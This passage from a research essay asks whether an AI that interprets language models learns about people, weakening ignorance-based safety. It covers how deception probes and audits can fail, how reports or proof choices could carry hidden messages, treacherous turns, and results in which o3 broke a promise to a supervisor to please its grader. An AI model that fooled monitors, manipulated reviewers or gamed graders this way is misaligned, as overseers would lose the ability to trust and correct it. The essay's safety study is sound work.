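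This happens even if the interpreter's operators erase its memory after every task, because it has to think about people again in the next one. Using private symbols doesn't solve the problem either. Garrabrant imagined overseers checking for something like mutual information between an AI's internal states and what humans do. The interpreter's states carry this kind of information while it works through the story of Dana and Luis, even if its only name for blame is u. The reason for ignorance that Garrabrant considered strongest is therefore among the first to weaken. It would hold fully only if the interpreter studied just the model's layout, or circuits that have nothing to do with people.

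A detector meant to catch a model deceiving can easily respond when the model is only processing text about deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, warn that probes for deception may respond to high-stakes vocabulary, villainous characters or role-play, and note that the designers of one such probe acknowledged that it can pick up deception as a topic. In the *AgentDecept* experiment, Google's Gemini had committed the deceptive acts, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records of those acts. The probe found a strong signal even though GLM had deceived nobody. That is useful to an auditor searching the records for deception, but an honest interpreter studying the same records might well trigger the probe too.

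People can usually tell from a text whether the writer has adopted a deceptive plan or is only discussing one. Under the labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a model isn't being deceptive if it quotes, explains or evaluates a deceptive plan without adopting it. A probe used to monitor an interpreter would have to detect the same difference in activations.

Some evidence suggests that a probe could learn to do so. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares probes for different types of deception. Each probe should do best on its own type, but probes ranked in the top three on their own type in only 8 of 16 cases, and many did well at detecting hoaxes, evasion and forgery. The paper suggests that the probes partly detect a shared intention to deceive. However, a shared response to the topic of deception might produce a similar pattern, and the paper does not establish how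 much of the signal is intent. The matching denials that Hollinsworth and colleagues used are better evidence because both had the same topic. But both models were speaking for themselves, and neither was honestly describing another system's lie.

Overseers might do better to separate the interpreter's thoughts about characters in a text from its thoughts about its own reviewers. Language models can track which state belongs to whom, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 does with the emotions of two speakers. But this separation would also be imperfect, because an interpreter could rehearse a plan for influencing its reviewer as a story about an imaginary reviewer.

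Garrabrant pointed out that closer oversight also gives away some information, because when people judge how an AI reasons, and not just its results, the AI learns something about them from their feedback. Shah hadn't appreciated this before and accepted it. He guessed that such feedback might increase what a physics AI learns about people tenfold, a number he made up for illustration, but would add only about 1 per cent for an AI that works in marketing. An interpreter that has to predict human text is much closer to the marketing AI, so supervising its reasoning closely would add little to what it already learns about people. With a physics AI, the added information might be a good reason to judge only the results.

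### How long ignorance would help

Shah agreed that ignorance would make a science-only AI safer for a while. An AI carries out a *treacherous turn* if it behaves well until it can successfully act against its operators. Shah thought an AI somewhat more capable than people would probably fail at a treacherous turn if it knew nothing about them. He was much more worried about an AI far beyond human ability. If it had goals, it might want more resources and so have a reason to study the outside world. Once it started, it could learn about people very quickly.

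Garrabrant wanted to rely on ignorance only temporarily. He hoped an AI of this kind could produce technology that would make a safer approach possible, and he accepted that this postpones the task of building human values into the future. On this view, leakage from a language model is harmful because it could shorten the period in which ignorance is useful, by giving a moderately capable AI the knowledge that a far more capable one would acquire anyway.

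Shah preferred to put the effort into overseeing AI systems that do model people. In his comments on the 2019 essay, he argued that the most useful AI will be the one with the most information about what humans want. Developers could accept a less informed AI only if they faced little competition or had agreed not to build the more useful kind. In the conversation, he made an offhand estimate that a plan based on oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. He still favoured steering advanced AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

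Garrabrant was less hopeful about every plan, including his own. He acknowledged that an AI that doesn't learn to reason from people would have to develop its own way of reasoning through something like evolution, and that its thinking might be alien and hard to follow. But he thought this risk differed in kind from the risk of manipulation, so researchers should work on both approaches.

A simple calculation shows why two different protections are worth having, and what a leak does to them. Suppose that ignorance and oversight would each prevent 60 per cent of the disasters that might otherwise happen. If they fail independently, together they prevent

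1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84,

or 84 per cent. If they always fail together, the figure is only 60 per cent. An interpreter with usable knowledge of its overseers is no longer ignorant and is also better at fooling them, so one leak can defeat both protections at once.

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, raised a more basic objection in 2021. He worried that an AI trained to answer questions might learn to give the answers a human would give, even if it knew they were wrong. Hiding information about people would make that harder. If the AI had no such information, Christiano wrote, the worry that it would reuse a model of humans to answer questions would disappear. But he expected some information to get through, since anything people make reveals something about how they think. He allowed that moderate leakage might be fine, though it would make him uncomfortable.

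His deeper concern was that the plan amounts to *security through obscurity*, the practice of relying on attackers not to find out how a system works. The plan depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at discovering things. Cryptographers prefer to assume that the attacker knows the method and to hide only a key, which can be short, random and easy to replace. Facts about how people think are neither short nor random, they show up in almost everything people make, and nobody can replace them after a leak. Christiano said that he might return to hiding information if other approaches failed, but that he was not nearly that desperate.

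Giving the AI a language model to explain makes his objection more serious. An AI that sees only physics data has to infer what people are like from faint traces, which might take a great deal of ability. A language model contains a compressed record of the facts the operators were hiding.

### How much leakage is too much

Kumar and Garrabrant wrote in *Thoughts on Human Models* that if modelling people is a bad idea, "it is best to not do it at all". They described this as an all-or-nothing choice that developers should make early. But they conceded that even abstract puzzles leak some information about people. If every useful task does, developers cannot avoid leakage entirely, and they need some idea of how much is acceptable to make a safety case.

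In his conversation with Garrabrant, Shah preferred to rate how much an AI models humans on a scale from 0 to 10. He said that an AI's place on the scale depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether its training feedback comes from people. Another reader of the 2019 essay warned that reducing the total amount of human modelling might leave an AI with modelling that is mostly implicit and hard to find.

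The two positions conflict less if the different benefits of ignorance decline at different rates. For audits, the earliest leakage may do the most damage. Suppose again that one report in ten is good and that good reports always pass. If a share q of the bad reports also passes, a report that passes is good with probability

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9q).

This probability falls from 0.69 to 0.53 when q rises from 5 to 10 per cent, but only from 0.20 to 0.18 when q rises from 45 to 50 per cent. If q grows steadily with leakage, operators who rely on audits have good reason to prevent even small leaks, as Kumar and Garrabrant's advice implies.

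Manipulation is probably different, because deliberately influencing a reviewer requires connecting a fair amount of knowledge, such as what the reviewer wants, how they read a report and which messages affect them. An interpreter can do almost nothing with the single fact that its puzzle designer likes symmetry. A small leak could therefore be harmless, as Christiano allowed, until the interpreter can connect what it has learned. The threshold is different again for overseers who monitor the AI's thoughts, who can tolerate a rare thought about people but not a job that consists of such thoughts.

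A language model arguably leaks information about humans in a different way than the puzzles do, not just in a larger amount. A puzzle reveals a few habits of one designer, and an AI gains little from noticing them unless they help it solve the puzzle. A language model covers how a vast number of people react in situations that the operators would never show the AI, and an interpreter is rewarded for finding and explaining those patterns. Learning about people becomes part of the task instead of a side effect. If Shah is right that the task mainly determines an AI's place on the scale, moving it from physics to the detailed interpretation of language models moves it a long way up.

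How much the language model adds to an existing leak depends on the depth of the explanation. It adds only a little if the interpreter describes just the model's layout.

### Whether knowledge brings a motive

An interpreter that understands people perfectly is harmless if it has no reason to manipulate them. Some researchers want to base AI safety on this principle instead of on ignorance. *The Scientist AI* describes a mind that predicts what will happen without preferring any outcome. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes training an AI to explain its data and estimate probabilities, and argues that understanding is intrinsically safer than acting. If developers could show that such a system had no goals, they could let it know about people. The ignorance safety case is meant for developers who can't show this and want some protection in case their AI turns out to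 have goals.

An experiment on a model's beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, helps separate the effects of knowledge and motive. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. Others learned the reverse. The researchers then gave the models a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

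| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both versions received the same information, but the later one acted on it far more. Related tests of coding style suggest that the extra training mainly increased its tendency to serve the grader, rather than its ability to apply what it had read. When no grader was involved, its sensitivity to the preferences of users and developers changed comparatively little during training. In this case, most of the model's motive came from training, and its knowledge determined how it acted on that motive.

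A language model's training text might also be a source of motives. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* cites earlier work suggesting that models trained to predict text may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. An interpreter doesn't acquire such a drive by describing it. The danger is greater if the interpreter learns by distillation, because it is then training itself to produce what the target model would produce. The same paper notes that a sufficiently capable AI may develop such drives whatever its goals are, because they are useful for almost any purpose. In that case, withholding human text from an AI would not prevent it from developing them.

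Knowledge an AI already has can also make a motive easier to learn. Højmark and colleagues expect more training to increase reward-seeking because the strategy of working out what a grader rewards scores well in many different environments. An AI with no representation of the grader can't use that strategy, although it may still stumble on behaviour the grader rewards. If human reviewers score an interpreter's reports, and the interpreter has learned from a language model what reviewers are like, each round of training can reward it for using that knowledge on them.

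## Ways to limit what the interpreter learns, and how to measure it

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher better known as Davidad, proposed the strictest rule for keeping an AI ignorant. In a short online post, *Side-channels*, he argued that developers can stop an AI from learning any particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry if they meet two conditions. They have to run it in a sandbox without a clock, network connection or source of randomness, and train it only on inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where "octopus minds made of organosilicon" had built it and atoms worked differently.

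Bayes' rule explains why this should work. After the AI receives an input x, the odds that it is in our world and not in the octopuses' are

P(ours | x) / P(octopus | x) = [P(x | ours) / P(x | octopus)] × [P(ours) / P(octopus)].

If x is equally likely in both worlds, the ratio in the first bracket on the right is 1 and the odds stay the same. This is true however intelligent the interpreter is, so Christiano's complaint about security through obscurity doesn't apply to the rule.

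Readers of the post worried about the hardware. Rounding errors, for instance, can reveal how a computer divides a long sum between its processors, and cosmic rays can flip bits in memory. Davidad thought such channels were extremely narrow. He cited a rate of at most 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, and up to 3 million device-hours to train the language model GPT-3, which gives

(3 × 10⁶) × (20 / 10⁹) = 0.06 faults

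per training run. Some readers still thought a program might find something that works as a timer and use it to read data it shouldn't. But what leaks through hardware is mostly information about computers, and very little of it would concern people.

A language model's weights fail the rule by a wide margin, because octopus minds would write different things, and training on their text would produce different weights. Data about real chemistry fails too, because it would not occur in a universe with other atoms, so even a science-only AI breaks the rule as Davidad stated it. A weaker rule would be enough to keep an AI ignorant of people. It would require the AI's inputs to be just as likely if some other kind of mind in our own universe had built it. This would allow spectra and protein structures but exclude language models and a good deal of engineering. Designing a faster chip, for example,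 requires knowing what existing factories can make, and people built those factories for their own purposes.

### Studying other networks instead

Davidad's best example of a safe input is a program playing Go against itself. A riskier but more useful one is a simulator in which objects with random shapes obey Newton's laws. Networks trained on data like this would be fairly safe for an interpreter to study, although the rules of Go and the design of the networks still reveal a little about the people who made them.

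ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of such networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC trained them on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For ARC, explaining a network means estimating how well it performs by reasoning from its weights instead of testing it on examples. For a 10-parameter network that takes two numbers as input, ARC deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

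The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden units do. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. But ARC could not use this knowledge to estimate the network's accuracy as well as it could by simply testing the network. Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, still described such estimates as surprisingly difficult.

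A science-only interpreter could therefore do useful work without studying a language model. Language models can easily perform the AlgZoo tasks, so ARC considers understanding these small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models. But somebody would then have to apply the methods to language models. Human researchers could do it, or an AI that already knows about people, but neither would combine the science-only interpreter's skill with its ignorance of people.

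The methods might also need human data when they are applied beyond the toy networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers networks with random weights. It suggests that handling trained networks will probably require access to the training history, to identify the structure that training produced. For a language model, that history records how the weights changed as the model trained on human writing.

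A network that sorts numbers doesn't flatter or deceive anyone, so the interpreter can't use it to study deception. Developers could train small networks to play an invented game in which bluffing helps players win, and have the interpreter study those. This would usefully teach it how networks represent deception, but it would also teach it how deception works.

### Removing memorised facts

If the target has to be a language model, operators could remove some of its knowledge first. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to suppress memorised text without first listing what to remove. Curvature is how sharply the model's loss rises when its weights move away from their trained values. Each memorised passage depends on its own narrow set of directions in the weights, so these directions have almost no curvature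 when averaged over a lot of text, while directions that many passages share keep a high average curvature.

Merullo and colleagues split a weight matrix into components and gave each the score

λᵢ μⱼ,

where μⱼ measures the activity entering along input direction j, and λᵢ measures how strongly the loss responds along output direction i. They kept the highest-scoring components until these made up 60 per cent of the total score, and deleted the rest. They did this in three late layers of OLMo 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters.

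| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The original model completed 99.9 per cent of the memorised passages word for word, while the edited one completed 3.4 per cent of those from its training data and 16.1 per cent of a separate set of historical quotations. The edit reduced recall of rare facts far more than recall of common ones. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 per cent, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city hardly changed.

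This edit removes the wrong knowledge for limiting leakage. It deletes knowledge that few passages use but keeps what many share, such as the link between accusation and apology. The edited model also did very well on a test of everyday common sense. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect further training to bring some back. The edit is also a problem for safety work because it made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, so an interpreter would be explaining a slightly different model from the one people use.

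Developers could instead train a new model that never learns the facts. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues replaced names in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. The resulting models did little better than chance when answering factual questions from memory, but beat ordinary models of the same size when the answer was in a supplied text. The replacement software missed 10 to 13 per cent of names, and some descriptions still identified people. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a model that keeps common knowledge and reasoning in a small base model and rare facts in a separate bank of parameters. Operators could withhold that bank from the interpreter.

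All three methods would help protect particular people, including a reviewer whose own writing was in the training data, but none would remove information about human psychology. A model that has read "PERSON184 apologised to PERSON185" can learn as much about apologies as one that has read "Luis apologised to Dana", and the placeholders also mark which words refer to people.

### Scrambling the tokens

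A language model handles tokens as numbers from a list, and operators could shuffle the list before giving the model to the interpreter. If f is the original model and π is the secret shuffle, the scrambled model f′ satisfies

f′(π(x)) = π(f(x)).

The model makes the same predictions as before under different labels, because token numbers are arbitrary. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) makes the related point that if a model reads "person" as a single token, the scrambled form "peorsn" is an unrelated token to it.

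Shuffling the tokens is a substitution cipher, like the puzzles in which each letter stands for another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange the alphabet, yet people solve these puzzles with a pencil, because the shuffle leaves the frequencies and combinations of letters intact. With 100,000 tokens, the shuffle takes about 1.5 million bits to write down, so nobody could guess it, but it likewise preserves every relation between tokens, and feature 812 would still precede feature 3,047.

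Relabelling tokens hides much less than shuffling words, because it preserves both word order and which words occur together. Experiments suggest that models can learn a lot even from shuffled text. *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?* (2022) reports that models trained on sentences with their words in random order did almost as well on later tasks as models trained on normal sentences, probably because the shuffled sentences still showed which words occur together. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) found that such models even recovered some local word order, partly from pieces of words that had stayed next to each other.

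An interpreter that had read scientific papers in English would have a further advantage. According to *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), GPT-4 could restore sentences with the letters inside each word scrambled, even though the scrambling changed the tokens drastically. GPT-4 had already learned what English sentences look like. An interpreter without English would have to start from numbers and chemistry, as in the anchor argument.

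Scrambling is more useful against consultation, because an interpreter without the key can't test its draft reports on the target model. Operators who hold the key can still translate the interpreter's findings, so scrambling sacrifices fairly little safety value. The protection ends if the interpreter works out the key, which becomes much easier if it ever sees the same text in both plain and scrambled form.

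### Interpreters without memory

Operators could start a fresh interpreter for each task and delete it afterwards. No single interpreter would then build up knowledge of people over months of study, although a very capable one might learn a lot within a single task.

The deeper the explanation, the more this costs. To explain how a model decides whether to apologise, an interpreter may need thousands of experiments that build on each other. If every interpreter starts from nothing, each has to leave notes for the next, and the notes become the memory. Suppose 1,000 interpreters work in turn and each adds a 30-page report of at most 720,000 bits. The file can then reach

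1,000 × 720,000 bits = 720 million bits = 90 megabytes,

which is about two to three times what the matrices that turned Llama into Centaur could store. With one page each, the limit is 3 megabytes. That is a much tighter bound, but it still leaves room for several psychology textbooks.

A memory limit also fails if the developers train later interpreters on the successful work of earlier ones. Training would store the lessons in the weights, so deleting notes wouldn't remove them.

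### Accepting only proofs

Operators could restrict what the interpreter sends back instead of what it learns. If it can submit only formal proofs about a network, a simple program can check them, and persuasive writing gives it no advantage.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* tested this on 151 small networks that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy. The crudest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Proofs that draw on an understanding of the network need far less computation but guarantee a lower minimum accuracy.

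| What the proof does | Computing operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Checks the network's three pathways separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also uses how the pathways work | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The method accepts explanations from any source. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a verifier program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a worst-case bound on performance. People would not need to read the explanation, so the interpreter could write it in private symbols and the operators would see only the bound. A bound given to three decimal places carries about 10 bits, which leaves very little room for manipulation. The interpreter would have more room if people read the proofs themselves, because a theorem usually has many valid proofs and the choice between them can carry a message.

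The main technical obstacle is that small errors multiply. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to generate proofs automatically from a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features for several layers. If εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + δₗ,

where Kₗ is the most that layer l can magnify an existing error and δₗ is the new error it adds. With K = 2 and δ = 0.01 at every layer, the bound after 30 layers is 0.01 × (2³⁰ − 1), or more than 10 million, even if the actual error is tiny. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* obtained meaningful bounds within individual layers of one type, but not for a whole model, and the procedure isn't yet practical for large models.

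A proof also needs a precise statement to prove. "Outputs the largest of four numbers" is easy to formalise, but formalising "never misleads its users" would require someone to define what misleads people, and the interpreter would then receive that definition. Restricting the output to proofs doesn't reduce leakage either, because an interpreter may need to know a great deal about people to prove a tight bound on how well a model predicts human writing. The restriction does protect the audit's independence, so it answers premise 4 but not premise 2.

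### Why leakage is hard to measure

To test whether any of these measures worked, operators could have a second AI, the adversary, inspect the interpreter's internal states and try to extract facts about people. If the adversary can't extract any, the internal states may not contain them.

One problem with this, raised in the discussion under Christiano's 2021 post, is that training the adversary to answer questions about people may teach it the answers. It would then succeed even if the interpreter knew nothing. If the developers prevent this by giving the adversary little training or computing power, it may miss knowledge that the interpreter stores in a form that is hard to extract.

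Mutual information avoids the problem in theory, because it treats the secret as a random quantity that the adversary can't observe directly. But here the secret is what humans are like, and that doesn't vary within a single world, so nothing can correlate with it. To measure mutual information, developers would have to repeat the whole training process in many worlds with different humans and see whether the interpreter's states changed to match.

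Probes have a smaller version of the same problem, since a powerful probe can learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. A common check, covered in the survey by Barez and colleagues, is a *control task*, in which the labels are random. If a probe learns the random labels as easily as the real ones, its success on the real ones gives little information about the model.

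Developers could also create different worlds on a small scale. They might write a program to generate stories about invented creatures, and toss a coin to decide whether the creatures apologise or attack when accused. They would then train a target model on the stories, let an interpreter study it, and ask an adversary to infer the result of the toss from the interpreter's states. The adversary couldn't have learned the answer elsewhere. If it is right in nine out of ten worlds, the interpreter's states carry at least 0.53 bits about the toss, the same as the gain from reading the apology feature. This would measure leakage properly, but only for psychology simple enough to generate by program.

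### A feasible experiment

Developers could investigate real psychology by comparing interpreters that differ only in what they have studied. They would first train a small model on non-human data, such as machine-generated proofs, simulated physics and programs written by other programs, and teach it to analyse networks like those in AlgZoo. Then they would make four copies of it.

| Copy | What it studies | What the comparison rules out |
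|---|---|---|
| A | A language model running on human text | – |
| B | A network trained on simulated physics | Gains from learning how trained networks work in general |
| C | A network with random weights | Gains from extra practice alone |
| D | The human text without the language model | Gains that come from the text and not from the network |

The three networks should have the same design and size. Cohen and colleagues matched their models this way so that they could attribute any difference in performance to the missing names.

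Copies A, B and C would explain their targets in four stages of increasing depth. They would describe which parts connect (layout), predict later activations from earlier ones (algorithm), learn which inputs activate each feature (meaning), and reproduce the target's output on new inputs without running it (prediction). Copy D would train on the text for as long as copy A worked. The developers would save each copy at every stage and test how well it predicts human choices.

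The Psych-101 collection could supply some of the choices, but the developers would have to rewrite its tasks as numbers because the interpreter can't read the instructions. The tests also need to include behaviour that general reasoning would get wrong. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) warns that a model can answer correctly through reasoning or superficial cues, without having stored the relevant knowledge. An interpreter could guess that people return to a machine that pays out. It would have more trouble predicting choices in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often reject very unequal ones.

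Every copy would practise on the same small set of human choices before the test, to learn its format. They would all learn something about people from the practice, as the adversary does, but they would have the same opportunity to do so. What matters is the difference between them:

leakage = (fall in A's loss) − (fall in a control's loss).

Suppose every copy starts at 0.69, the loss from guessing between two options. If A's loss falls to 0.60 and B's to 0.66, leakage is 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06. These losses mean that A gives people's actual choices a typical probability of about 55 per cent, and B about 52 per cent. The developers should repeat the test with increasing numbers of practice examples, because an interpreter may have learned a pattern without knowing what it refers to, and it would then learn faster once the examples supplied the link.

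Before any of this, the developers should check whether the language model itself predicts the choices. If it can't, premise 1 fails for that model and the other results mean little. Otherwise, the results would bear on the premises as follows.

| Result | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|
| A's lead over B and C grows with depth | Supports premises 2 and 3 |
| A does no better than D | The leak may come from the text, which weakens premise 2 |
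| A predicts the language model's output on new text but never beats B at predicting people | Weakens premise 3 |
| A beats B only after practice on human choices | Supports premise 3 only where operators' feedback could supply such examples |

Premise 4 needs a separate test with human reviewers. Each copy would write reports on small networks, some with planted errors, and earn a reward for approval. If A gets more of its flawed reports approved than B does, leakage has damaged the audit. To detect a rise from 10 to 15 per cent in the share of flawed reports that are approved, reviewers would have to check nearly 700 flawed reports from each copy, assuming the usual statistical standards.

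A negative result would be hard to interpret. ARC's experience suggests that a small interpreter might not get far beyond layout on a real language model, so A might show no leakage only because it had explained so little. The developers would need to show that A had reached each depth, and repeat the experiment with larger interpreters to see whether leakage grows with ability. A positive result would be more informative, because an interpreter much stronger than A could presumably learn at least as much about people from the same model.
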